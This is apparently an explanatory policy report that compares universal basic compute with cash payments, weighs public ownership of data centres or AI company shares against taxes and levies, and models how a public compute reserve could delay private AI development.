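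The small size of public programmes weighs against the claim that they mainly enrich suppliers. Britain's £1 billion over five years is a tiny part of the nearly $1 trillion that the world spends each year on AI chips and data centres, and companies receive no public money for the credits they donate. Suppliers gain more from the habits that users form in a small programme than from sales to it. A student who learns on Nvidia's software or Microsoft's cloud is likely to ask for the same tools at work. Britain plans to buy from several suppliers, reserve part of its capacity for new kinds of chip and let users move their work easily between systems. These measures are easier to adopt while the programme is small than they would be once thousands of researchers had built their software around one company's products.

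## Should people be given compute instead of cash?

Research programmes give computing time to applicants who persuade reviewers that they will use it well. Universal basic compute would give it to everyone and let each person decide how to use it. Sam Altman suggested the idea on the All-In podcast in May 2024, about a year and a half before he called for a national reserve of computing power.

### Altman's suggestion and its rivals

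According to TechSpot, Altman had long campaigned for a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. On a podcast, he wondered whether the future might look more like universal basic compute. Everybody would get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a model OpenAI had not yet built, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* gives the reasoning. Once AI is part of most work, a unit of a leading model could be worth more than money, because its holder would "own like part of the productivity". Altman did not say how big the slice would be or who would pay for it.

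In the same conversation, Altman doubted that money would solve all of people's problems or make them happy, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. But he also made the usual economic argument for cash, saying that if the government simply gave people money, "they would make good decisions, and the market would do its thing".

Altman had backed a large trial of cash payments, and its results came out two months later. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50. Those receiving $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, reports that such trials generally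 find small effects on work and improvements in well-being and income security.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has since argued, in an August essay, that the main danger of AI is concentrated control, and that everyone should have a capable personal agent, a model that carries out tasks for its user. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) compares his proposal with Seoul's policy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers cash. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he wants governments to pay everyone an income, funded by a tax on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax. Altman turned towards collective ownership this year.

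Growiec and colleagues describe a plan that falls between giving people compute and giving them cash. Countries would cap their production of compute and robots, auction tradable permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". People would receive money, but the amount would rise and fall with what companies would pay for the permits.

### GPU-hours, allowances and subscriptions

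A compute entitlement can take three forms, which differ in who can use them and who can sell them.

| Form | What the holder gets | Skill needed | Can the holder sell it? | What decides its future value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw GPU-hours | Time on an accelerator, to run any program | Considerable | Yes, if the law allows | The rental market |
| Allowance of AI use | Credits to spend on finished models | Little | Only if providers allow it | How many credits providers charge for each task |
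| Subscription | Access to one service for a fixed period | Little | Usually not | The provider's choice of model and usage limits |

Seoul's city government gives 1,000 high school students and older learners on its education platform up to 10,000 credits a month for as long as nine months, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul Learn offers students free access to ChatGPT, other premium AI tools* (2026). The credits are worth about $14 a month, and learners can spend them on nine families of models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, $14 would rent an H100 for about five hours, but most of these students would not know how to use one.

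Altman's "slice of GPT-7's compute" could mean either a share of the machines or a share of the model's output. If OpenAI found a way to run GPT-7 on half as many accelerators, someone who owned GPU-hours would get twice as many answers from them, while someone who owned the right to a million words of output would still get a million words, and OpenAI would keep the saving. A share of output would also be worth nothing if OpenAI withdrew the model, unless the terms guaranteed a replacement.

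### How much a share would be worth

Suppose the US government ran a million H100s all year and divided the time equally among 340 million people:

1,000,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours ÷ 340,000,000 people ≈ 26 GPU-hours each

At $2.74 an hour, each share would be worth about $71 a year, or just under $6 a month. Depending on the supplier's price, it could be worth anywhere from $38 to $180 a year. A million H100s have about two thirds of the computing power of Colossus 2, so even a programme on the scale of the largest data centres would give each person less per month than Seoul gives each of its 1,000 learners.

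How much AI use this provides depends on the model. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a mid-sized model produces 1,000 tokens a second per accelerator across all its users, 26 GPU-hours a year would yield about 94 million tokens, or roughly 190,000 words a day. A much larger model might produce only 50 tokens a second per accelerator, which would give a person about 10,000 words a day. That is plenty for conversation, but an agent working on a long programming task could use it up in minutes.

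The shares would cost the government less than they were worth. At about $10,500 a year for each accelerator and its electricity, a million accelerators would cost $10.5 billion a year before staff, or $31 per person, while their hours would rent for $71 per person. The government could provide the same benefit by renting out the machines and sending everyone the $71 in cash, because the gain comes from owning accelerators while rents are high.

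To match the $1,000 a month in the cash trial, each person would need about 4,380 GPU-hours a year, or half of one GPU's time. Supplying Americans alone would take 170 million H100s, more than three times as many as the world will have bought by the end of this year. At present, universal basic compute could therefore add a little to people's incomes but could not replace them.

Altman's argument concerns a future in which AI does most work. A model by Growiec and colleagues supports part of it. They assume that AI eventually performs every essential task but still needs physical machines to do so. Software then becomes abundant, machines become the scarce input, and the share of income going to the owners of machines, including compute and robots, rises towards 100%. Under those assumptions, a share of compute would be a share of almost everything people earn.

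However, the holder would need a share of a growing total rather than a fixed number of hours. If the rent of an H100 fell by half, 26 GPU-hours would be worth $35. A share of a fleet that grew 2.6-fold in a year, as world capacity recently has, would keep its value unless rents fell by more than 60%. A fixed cash payment has a similar weakness in a fast-growing economy, and Growiec and colleagues recommend linking it to national output or the capital stock.

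### What governments have given their citizens

No country has given its people GPU-hours. Malta, South Korea and a few others have given them AI services, or are about to.

Malta announced its scheme with OpenAI in May. Citizens and residents aged 14 and over who complete a free online course of about two hours can choose a year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot, according to the Miami Herald. According to MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, the University of Malta developed the course, and people sign in with their national electronic identity. OpenAI (2026) said the programme would also reach Maltese citizens abroad.

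More than 29,000 people registered for the course in the first seven weeks and 15,839 finished it, according to BusinessNow.mt. By 3 November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Completions slowed from about 2,300 a week to roughly 900. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* puts the number of eligible residents at 574,000, so fewer than 6% had earned a subscription after almost six months. The true rate is somewhat higher if that number includes children under 14. The government has not said how many people use the subscription or what for.

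Malta has not published the price either. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused to release the contract because it contains commercially sensitive information, though he offered to show it to an opposition MP in confidence. If each subscription cost $20 a month, typical for a personal plan, the 32,000 would have cost about $7.7 million. Subscriptions for all 574,000 people would cost $138 million, more than the €100 million fund for AI and digital services that helps to pay for the scheme. Malta probably negotiated a discount, since OpenAI gains many potential customers when the free year ends.

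South Korea's "AI for All" is far larger. On 15 December three groups of companies, led by the telecoms firms SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao, will launch free services for the whole population, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). People will get general chatbots and agents that connect to government systems, with no usage limits. The agents should be able to issue official certificates and help with welfare applications.

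The government is contributing very little hardware for a promise of that size. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) reports that the three groups share 512 Nvidia B200 accelerators this year. These are equivalent to about 1,150 H100s, enough to give each of 51 million people 12 minutes of H100 time a year. Matching the American example of 26 hours each would take about 130 times as many chips. The 512 are meant for developing the service, and from 2027 the government will pay part of the running costs. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) reports that it plans to withdraw its support gradually once the operators earn money from the service. Whether use is unlimited in practice will therefore depend on how much the companies are willing to spend. Naver, the country's largest internet platform, stayed out, reportedly because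 it expected too little return.

About 23 million Koreans already use generative AI regularly, but only about 2 million pay for it. The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* reports that ChatGPT alone had 23.45 million Korean users in April. Some of the new service's users will move from a free American chatbot to a free Korean one. The government wants that, because it hopes domestic models will improve as more people use them. Kim and Han report a government target of at least 80% domestic models, while The Next Web reports that the bidding rules require at least 50%.

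Singapore and Malaysia offer subscriptions to narrower groups. Since September, Singaporean citizens aged 18 and over who attend one of more than 200 listed courses have been able to claim six months of a premium AI tool (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*). The choices include ChatGPT Plus and Manus, an AI agent (Oh, 2026, *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub*). In July, Malaysia announced free subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star, 2026, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*).

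Taiwan has chosen cash, sending every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025, according to Prochazka (2026), in *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*. Santens (2026), in *ITSA Newsletter*, which campaigns for basic income, reported in September that the 2027 budget would include another NT$10,000 each as an "AI dividend". That is roughly $300, four times the value of the American share of 26 GPU-hours. To give its 23.6 million people the same value in compute, Taiwan would have to run about 300,000 H100s all year.

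### How a grant of compute differs from cash

Economists call a benefit given as a good or service an in-kind transfer. Whether it differs from cash depends mainly on whether people can sell it and how much of it they would have bought anyway.

A grant that people can sell is worth its market price, less the cost of selling:

value to the holder = hours × price − cost of selling

Someone who receives 26 GPU-hours and wants none can sell them for $71. A programmer who wants 100 hours uses the 26 and buys 74 more, saving $71. Both are as well off as if they had received a $71 cheque, except that the first person has the trouble of selling. If brokers bought the hours in small lots and kept 15%, a seller would receive about $61. Hours also expire if nobody uses them, so a seller who waits too long gets nothing. A government that expected most people to sell could avoid these problems by renting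 out the machines itself and sending people the money.

A compute grant that people cannot sell is worth its full price only to those who would have bought at least that much. If a programmer who would have bought 100 hours, a light user who would have bought 6, and a person with no interest in AI each receive 26 hours, the grant is worth its full price only to the programmer.

The light user would use 16 hours if they were free. The first 6 save $16 that the user would have spent. The user would not have bought the next 10 at the market price of $2.74, so each is worth between $2.74 and nothing. If their value falls steadily across that range, they average $1.37 each and add $14. The last 10 hours go unused, so the whole grant is worth $30 to the light user.

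| Person | Hours bought without a grant | Value of a grant that can be sold | Value of a grant that cannot be sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 100 | $71 | $71 |
| Light user | 6 | $71 | $30 |
| Person with no interest in AI | 0 | $71 | $0 |

Selling costs would reduce the third column slightly. Without resale, these three people get $101 of benefit from compute that could have rented for $213, and the person who uses AI least gets none. The programmer gets the full $71 but uses no more compute than before, except any bought with the saved money. Only the light user's behaviour changes much.

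A shared pool of compute wastes less than personal allotments because heavy users can use the capacity that others leave idle. Companies that sell subscriptions rely on this, expecting most customers to use little. South Korea's service also works this way, since nobody holds a personal block of hours that can expire. But a government that pays a company the full subscription price for every citizen, as Malta would at $20 a month, pays for a lot of use that never happens. It would do better to pay for actual use or negotiate a price based on it.

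A government could let people sell each year's compute hours once they arrive but refuse to enforce any contract that pledges later ones. Growiec and colleagues discuss universal basic capital, under which everyone would hold a share of the income from capital, and warn that the scheme would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate these holdings. The same would happen with compute entitlements if people could sell their rights to future hours. A person in debt might sell a lifetime of hours for a few hundred dollars, and a few buyers would end up with most of the entitlements. With the restriction, holders could still pool their hours for a common project, such as training a model for a minority language.

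### Reasons to give compute anyway

Cash gives people more choice, so the case for a grant of compute has to rest on something that cash cannot do as well.

A grant of compute protects people against price rises. If rents rose by 40%, as they did early this year, a grant of 26 hours would still provide 26 hours, while $71 in cash would buy only about 18. Gadenne, Norris, Singhal and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance* that more generous food rations in India raised poor households' calorie intake and made it depend less on market prices. South Korea gives a similar reason for its service, fearing that foreign companies might raise their fees or restrict use. But this protection matters less for compute than for food, because poor households spend a large part of their income on food and hardly anyone spends a large part on compute. The argument would become stronger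 if people came to need AI for their work or for dealing with the government, but even then the government could raise the cash payment whenever compute became more expensive.

**Benefits to other people.** If learning to use AI makes someone a better nurse or teacher, patients and pupils gain too, but the nurse or teacher will not consider that gain when deciding whether to pay for a subscription. A subsidy can correct this, but only if it leads to use that would not have happened otherwise. In the example above, it does so for the light user, who goes from 6 hours to 16, but not for the programmer. The benefit also depends on what people do with the extra hours. Malta and Singapore require a course to encourage new use and make it more valuable. This probably deters some of the people who know least about AI, and Malta's slowing enrolment suggests that the most willing people enrolled first.

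Governments can sometimes direct aid to poor people without checking incomes by offering something richer people do not want, such as plain porridge from a public kitchen. Compute would probably have the opposite effect. People with office jobs, good internet connections and some technical knowledge have the most use for it, so a free grant that could not be resold would benefit them more than a retired farmer. An allowance can still be well targeted to a group such as students, because schools can identify them.

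**Political support.** Taxpayers may accept paying for education, food or tools when they would object to giving the same amount in cash. A compute allowance might become as hard to cut as India's grain rations. Cash can also win political support, as in Taiwan, where lawmakers have repeatedly returned to it. AI companies have a reason to prefer compute grants, because a tax that funds cash payments takes money from them, while a government that buys subscriptions brings them money and customers. OpenAI says intelligence should be available as a utility, like electricity, and it has a programme that sells AI to governments. Support from taxpayers and companies could keep a compute grant in the budget even if people would rather have the money.

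### What experiments with food have found

The best evidence on cash and in-kind transfers comes from food programmes. In Mexico the government randomly assigned about 200 poor villages to receive monthly boxes of food, cash of similar value, or nothing. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) used this experiment to study how the transfers affected local prices.

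Both kinds of transfer make households better off, so they want to buy more food, but the boxes also bring food into the village. Food prices were roughly 4% lower in villages that received boxes than in those that received cash, and the difference was greater in remote places, where traders bring in fewer goods. For every 100 pesos of food a household received, it gained about another 11 pesos compared with cash, because the food it still bought was cheaper. Local farmers and shopkeepers bore the cost, since they sold at the lower prices.

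The boxes had much less effect on what people ate. In *Testing Paternalism* (2014), Cunha compared households' diets in the same experiment and found that the boxes raised total food consumption no more than cash did. Most families already bought more food than the box contained, so they used the box and spent the saved money elsewhere, as the programmer does with free GPU-hours. The boxes did change the consumption of particular items, and women and children took in slightly more of some nutrients, but health did not improve meaningfully more than it did with cash.

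Indonesia tested two ways of delivering an in-kind benefit by randomising when 105 districts switched from deliveries of rice to electronic vouchers, which families could spend on rice and eggs at private shops. Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Food Vouchers*, found that the households the programme was meant for received 46% more assistance in the districts with vouchers. Among the poorest 15% of households, poverty fell by 20%.

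The vouchers worked better because they went to named households on the official list. When rice arrived in bulk, villages often shared it among more families than the government intended, so the poorest got less than their full ration. Households with vouchers could also choose where to spend them, and the rice they got was of better quality. The experiment shows that the way a government delivers a benefit can matter as much as the type of benefit. It does not show that vouchers are better than cash, since both groups received food or something they could spend only on food.

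### How far the food results apply to compute

Mexico's result on prices probably applies only weakly to compute. A truck of food can lower prices in an isolated village because few other sellers can reach it. Data centres sell compute across borders, so a Maltese subscription does not noticeably change the price of a GPU-hour anywhere. A government would lower prices only by adding a lot of capacity that would not otherwise exist. Buying subscriptions adds demand but no supply, much as cash did in the Mexican villages.

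The result on consumption may not carry over to compute. A moderate box of food mostly replaces food the family would have bought, but many people buy no compute. About a third of Koreans had never used AI when the government opened bidding for its free AI service, and most of the rest pay nothing. A free service could change behaviour more than a box of food does, but the people it reaches may value it less than it costs. Existing free chatbots reduce the effect on behaviour, since anyone who wants light use can already have it.

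People cannot store unused GPU-hours as they can extra rice. A programme could let them carry credits forward, but the provider would then need enough accelerators for a month in which many people use their saved credits.

The Indonesian result applies most directly. Giving each person credits to spend with any approved provider resembles the voucher scheme, and signing one contract for everybody resembles the rice deliveries. Seoul's credits work with nine families of models, so a learner who finds one unhelpful can switch, and the companies have to compete for the credits. Malta offers two products and keeps the terms secret, so it is hard to judge whether citizens receive what the government paid for. With credits, unlike rice vouchers, a provider can quietly charge more for the same task. The government could reduce this risk by publishing each month how many credits each provider charges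 for a standard set of tasks.

On this evidence, cash is better than compute for raising incomes, especially for poor people, who are likely to use less compute than others. A limited compute allowance makes more sense for getting people to try AI, and a course or a helper may matter more than additional credits. Making the allowance easy to sell would make it less effective at getting people to try AI, since those who do not yet use AI would be the first to sell.

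Nobody has compared compute with cash in a proper experiment, although governments could do so cheaply. Malaysia has 100,000 subscriptions to give away. If more young people apply than there are subscriptions, it could draw the winners by lottery, offer cash of the same value to another randomly chosen group, and follow both groups and the remaining applicants for a year. It could also ask a sample of winners for the least money they would accept to give up the subscription. If most would take much less than the subscription cost the government, the government would be better off giving them cash.

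## Should the public own data centres, company shares or neither?

If AI moves income from workers to owners, a government that wants to pay people cash has reason to seek revenue that grows with AI. It could own data centres and rent them out, hold shares in AI companies, tax their profits, or make them hand over some of their compute.

| Arrangement | What the public owns | Income | Who bears losses? | Say over use |
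|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out public accelerators | The site and the chips | Rent, less running costs and new chips | Taxpayers | Full, within the rental contracts |
| Leasing a public site | Land, building and power connection | Fixed rent | The tenant for the chips; taxpayers if the tenant fails | Only what the lease provides |
| Company shares | Part of a company | Dividends and sales of shares | The fund and the people it pays | Votes, which count for little in a small stake |
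| Profit tax | Nothing | A share of profits in good years | Mostly the company's owners | None |
| Levy paid in compute | A right to some GPU-hours | Hours to use or sell | Companies for ageing chips; the government if rents fall | Full over its own hours, none over the rest |

Leasing a site is the option most familiar to American states. According to The Fulcrum, Oregon and Minnesota already put money from the use of state land into public investment funds. A data centre tenant would bring its own accelerators and replace them as they aged.

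### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper published on 6 April 2026, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to Futurism, the fund could invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI. It could pay its returns directly to citizens, but The Decoder points out that the paper does not explain where the money would come from. The paper also favours shifting taxes from wages towards company profits and capital gains, though *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that it names no corporate tax rate. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

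Altman went further in an interview on 30 April. He said a fixed cash payment could be useful but would not be enough once AI upset the balance between labour and capital, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", according to Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. Equities are company shares, and ownership "in compute" could mean public data centres, personal compute entitlements or a claim on companies' GPU-hours.

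Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a much more ambitious bill on 18 June. Companies working on AI with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50% tax, in shares, into a national fund, according to Roll Call (2026). His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public took a stake only in the AI part. Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, but about seven in ten Americans supported the idea in a June survey, according to Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace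 workers* (2026).

The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. Altman had raised the idea with President Trump, two cabinet members and Sanders, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. Under the proposal, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers would also each contribute 5%, although Quartz (2026) said it was unclear whether any of them would agree. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

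The government already holds shares in companies such as Intel. Schena counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, so a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth more than all of them combined. Income from these holdings goes to the government with no set purpose, and Schena knows of no rule that would direct AI income to people who lose work because of AI.

### How the Alaska Permanent Fund works

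Altman's model for the 5% fund is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has invested part of the state's oil income since 1976. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund* explains that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, the payments companies make for extracting its oil and minerals, must go into the fund's principal, which nobody may spend. Realised investment earnings go into a separate account, which lawmakers can spend up to a limit:

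yearly limit = 5% × average value of the fund over five earlier years

Averaging protects the budget from market swings. The fund's value fell by 7% between 2021 and 2022, but the yearly withdrawal kept rising. The withdrawal limit for the current fiscal year is $4 billion.

Alaskans receive only a small part of that as dividends. The 2025 dividend of $1,000 cost $685 million, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), less than a fifth of that year's withdrawal. Most of the rest paid for state services. Lawmakers set the amount each year, and since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years. The 2025 payment was the smallest ever after inflation, Juneau Independent (2026) reports, and this year's is also $1,000, plus a $200 energy supplement. Yet the fund earned 12.42% last fiscal year and reached $91.9 billion, according to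 Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). A national fund could grow as well and still pay citizens little, unless the law fixed their share.

Alaska's fund is worth about $134,000 for each person who received the 2025 dividend. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reports valuations at which 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic would together be worth $90.9 billion, almost the same as Alaska's whole fund. But divided among 340 million Americans, that would be about $267 each.

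The comparison with Alaska is also weak because the two funds would hold different assets. Alaska invests oil royalties in shares, bonds and property, so a fall in the oil price does limited damage to its existing savings. A fund of AI companies' shares would leave the public's savings in the industry that produced them. The closer equivalent would be a yearly royalty on AI companies' revenue, invested mostly outside AI.

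### A stake and a cluster of the same cost

OpenAI's funding round in March valued the company at $852 billion. A 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, and if the fund paid out 4% a year:

$42.6 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $125 each

$125 × 4% = $5 each per year

Even the $5 would be hard to pay at first. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Quartz (2026), so it has no profits to distribute. The fund would have to sell 4% of its shares each year, and would lose about a third of them in ten years. Selling would also be difficult before OpenAI listed on a stock exchange. In June The Decoder reported that the listing might slip to 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. That valuation would raise the payout to about $6.

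The same $42.6 billion would buy about 852,000 H100s at the earlier estimate of $50,000 each. If the cluster lost all its value over five years, the loss would be $8.5 billion a year, or $25 per American, five times the payout from the stake. If a third of the money went on buildings and power equipment that lasted 20 years, the loss would be about $19 per American a year.

Unlike the stake, the cluster would earn a large income straight away. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, it would bring in $59 per American a year after electricity if customers used every machine continuously. The result over five years depends heavily on how fast rents fall as the chips age.

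| Fall in rent each year | Rent per American over five years, after electricity | Gain or loss on the $125 spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $294 | +$169 |
| 25% | $177 | +$52 |
| 50% | $110 | −$15 |

These calculations leave out staff and interest. Borrowing the money at 4% would cost about $5 per person a year, as much as the stake would pay. The calculations also assume that the cluster is worth nothing after five years. The stake could by then be worth several times its starting value, or very little.

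Taxpayers would have to buy the cluster, but OpenAI would give the shares away. Its existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a slightly smaller part of the company. The offer is therefore good value for the public if the government gives nothing in return, but critics doubt that condition would hold. If the government had to pay the market price for either, the cluster would be the better choice if it needs compute or expects rents to hold up, but a poor one if it wants savings to last for generations.

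### Taxes and levies

A tax on profits can produce the same income as a stake. The US federal government taxes company profits at 21%. If a company earned $100 billion and paid out everything left after tax, a 5% stake would pay the government 5% of $79 billion, or about $4 billion. Raising the tax rate from 21% to 25% would bring in about the same amount, and the government would not have to manage or vote shares. The higher rate would also apply to companies founded later, and to banks or drugmakers that earn more by using AI.

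Shares rise in value as soon as investors expect profits, whereas a profit tax collects nothing from a company that is still losing money. A later Congress could also cut a tax rate more easily than it could return shares, although Alaska's experience suggests it could still divert the income from them.

Some taxes don't depend on profits. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier don't oppose public shareholdings outright, but they prefer to tax the energy that data centres use, as Elizabeth Warren has proposed, or the tokens that models produce. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $88 million a year from a site drawing a constant gigawatt. Customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

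A compute levy would require large owners to hand over a percentage of their GPU-hours. Five companies owned the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025. One percent of that capacity, running all year, would be worth $3.4 billion at October's rental prices, or $10 per American, twice the payout from the OpenAI stake. The actual yield would be lower, since some of those chips were not yet running and others are abroad. The companies would pay to replace old machines, and the public's capacity would grow with theirs.

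A law imposing a levy in compute would have to specify the type of chip, the network and the notice period, or companies would hand over time on their oldest accelerators at the quietest hours. If the government intended to sell the hours, collecting money would be simpler. A levy in compute is worth the trouble only if the government wants to use the hours itself, for research or emergencies, and wants protection from rising rents. The levy would add no new capacity, so other customers would have less.

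### The regulator as shareholder

A government that owns shares in a company it regulates has a conflict of interest, because relaxing a rule can raise the value of its shares. According to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (James, 2026), the report of the proposed stake came days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. If the government had already owned the stake, it would have had a financial reason to approve the model sooner.

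*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that public ownership would give companies more influence over the government. It points to Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and says that dependence on those companies has held back the country's climate policy. Norway also depends on oil through production and taxes, which weakens the example. A government that relied on an AI tax would also be tempted to protect the industry.

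The effect on voters depends on the size of the stake. A $42.6 billion holding that pays $5 a person is too small to sway many of them, and the government already has a larger interest in OpenAI's future profits through the 21% tax. But officials might still favour a company whose success they had claimed as their own. A $7 trillion fund would pay everyone about $1,000 a year, and a rule that cut AI companies' value by a fifth would cost each person $200.

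Senator Bernie Sanders accepts this risk for the sake of control. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published by his office, argues that voting shares and equal representation on boards would let the government block harmful decisions. A 5% stake would not do that. But the government can get a veto without a large stake. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it stop plant closures and certain other decisions. Having an independent manager hold non-voting shares would reduce the conflict of interest, but the public would then have no say over how companies use AI.

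### Favours to established companies

A government that owns shares in OpenAI or Google has a reason to steer contracts towards them and away from newcomers. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* describes the government as a company's "chief salesperson". The speaker cites calls that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made to Elon Musk, Apple's Tim Cook and other technology leaders after the government invested in Intel. Intel's shares rose by nearly 400% in the following months. Axios notes that other chip companies' shares rose too, so Intel's rise alone doesn't show that government help caused it.

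If the government took a 5% stake in every leading developer, its stakes would give it no reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but it would still have a reason to favour both over a start-up outside the fund. A profit tax avoids this problem because the government collects from whichever company succeeds. Automatic contributions from every company that passed a certain size, as in Sanders's bill, would also avoid it if they continued after the first year, but his tax is a one-time charge.

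### A fall in AI prices

Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would lose no invested money, but if the $7 trillion fund halved in value, the $1,000 payment would fall towards $500, and people would lose income they had come to rely on. A five-year average like Alaska's would phase in the cut at about $100 a year but would not prevent it.

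One good argument for accepting some of this exposure is that the shares work as insurance against losing one's livelihood to AI. If AI replaces many workers, AI companies will probably be worth a great deal, and the fund will pay most when people most need the money. If AI disappoints, the payments will shrink, but more people will have kept their jobs.

The insurance fails if AI replaces workers but competition drives down the price of AI services. Customers would then get most of the gains, while the value of developers' shares and the rent from public data centres would fall. A fund that also owned shares in the companies using AI would still collect part of the gains, as would a tax on all company profits. OpenAI's April paper proposed this wider kind of fund, which would protect the public better than one holding only 5% stakes in a few AI developers.

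## Could a public reserve change the pace or direction of AI?

Shares in AI companies would give the public an income but little say over what the companies build. Control over chips could give a government more influence, because nobody can train a leading model without many thousands of them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use the term "allocation" for changing who gets compute in order to change which AI systems people build, and when. Compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can easily copy. Large clusters are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them.

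### Steering, spreading and slowing

A government can direct compute to uses it favours. Sastry and colleagues draw on the principle of differential technological development, developing technologies that reduce risk before those that increase it. For example, officials could give cheap compute to teams that repair software flaws, so that they can fix them before attackers get equally capable models.

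A reserve could also give a wider range of developers access to compute, as public research programmes do on a small scale. With a million H100-equivalents, 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, a government could supply ten new developers with 100,000 each, one fifteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Spreading compute this way can conflict with slowing AI down, because states may find it harder to agree on limits when more of them have large clusters.

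The simplest way to slow AI would be a yearly quota on chip production. Sastry and colleagues point out that a quota would raise prices, discourage companies from building new factories and leave officials with little say over who gets the chips. They sketch an alternative, a "compute reserve", in which one government or a group of them would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then resell them or lease time on them at a rate it chose.

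The reserve's managers might review the evidence on AI risks every six months. If progress looked too fast, they could fill at most half of private orders and hold the remaining chips for at least another six months. Those chips could earn back part of their cost by doing work that does not advance AI, such as rendering graphics. The paper has 19 authors, who disagree about which of its ideas, if any, governments should adopt.

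Such a reserve would be expensive. Spending on AI chips was about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, buying half of six months' production would cost about $60 billion, more than the Pentagon's $46 billion request, and sales have grown since. The managers would recover only part of the money by reselling the ageing chips.

### How long withholding would delay private developers

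Suppose the world's compute doubles every nine months and chipmakers cannot produce any more than they already plan to. If a government keeps a share s of all compute away from private developers, it sets them back by the time they need to grow by the missing amount:

delay in months = 9 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s))

Keeping 5% of the world's compute in a public reserve would delay AI advances by about 20 days, and keeping 20% would delay them by about three months. A nine-month delay would require keeping half.

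These delays do not keep growing, because private developers' compute still doubles every nine months, just slightly later than it would have. If the government takes a share of only new chips, not existing ones, the delay reaches its full length gradually. After one year, taking 5% of new chips would have delayed private developers by about 12 days, and taking 20% by about seven weeks.

To keep slowing private AI developers, the government would have to hold a growing share of the world's compute. If it wanted private compute to double every 18 months instead of every nine, it would need 37% of the total after one year, 60% after two and 75% after three.

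Chipmakers would probably respond to a large new buyer by making more chips, and private developers would then lose less than the reserve gained:

private loss ≈ reserve's share × response of private demand ÷ (response of private demand + response of supply)

The table assumes that private buyers cut their orders by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, as in the earlier estimate of the Pentagon's effect on prices.

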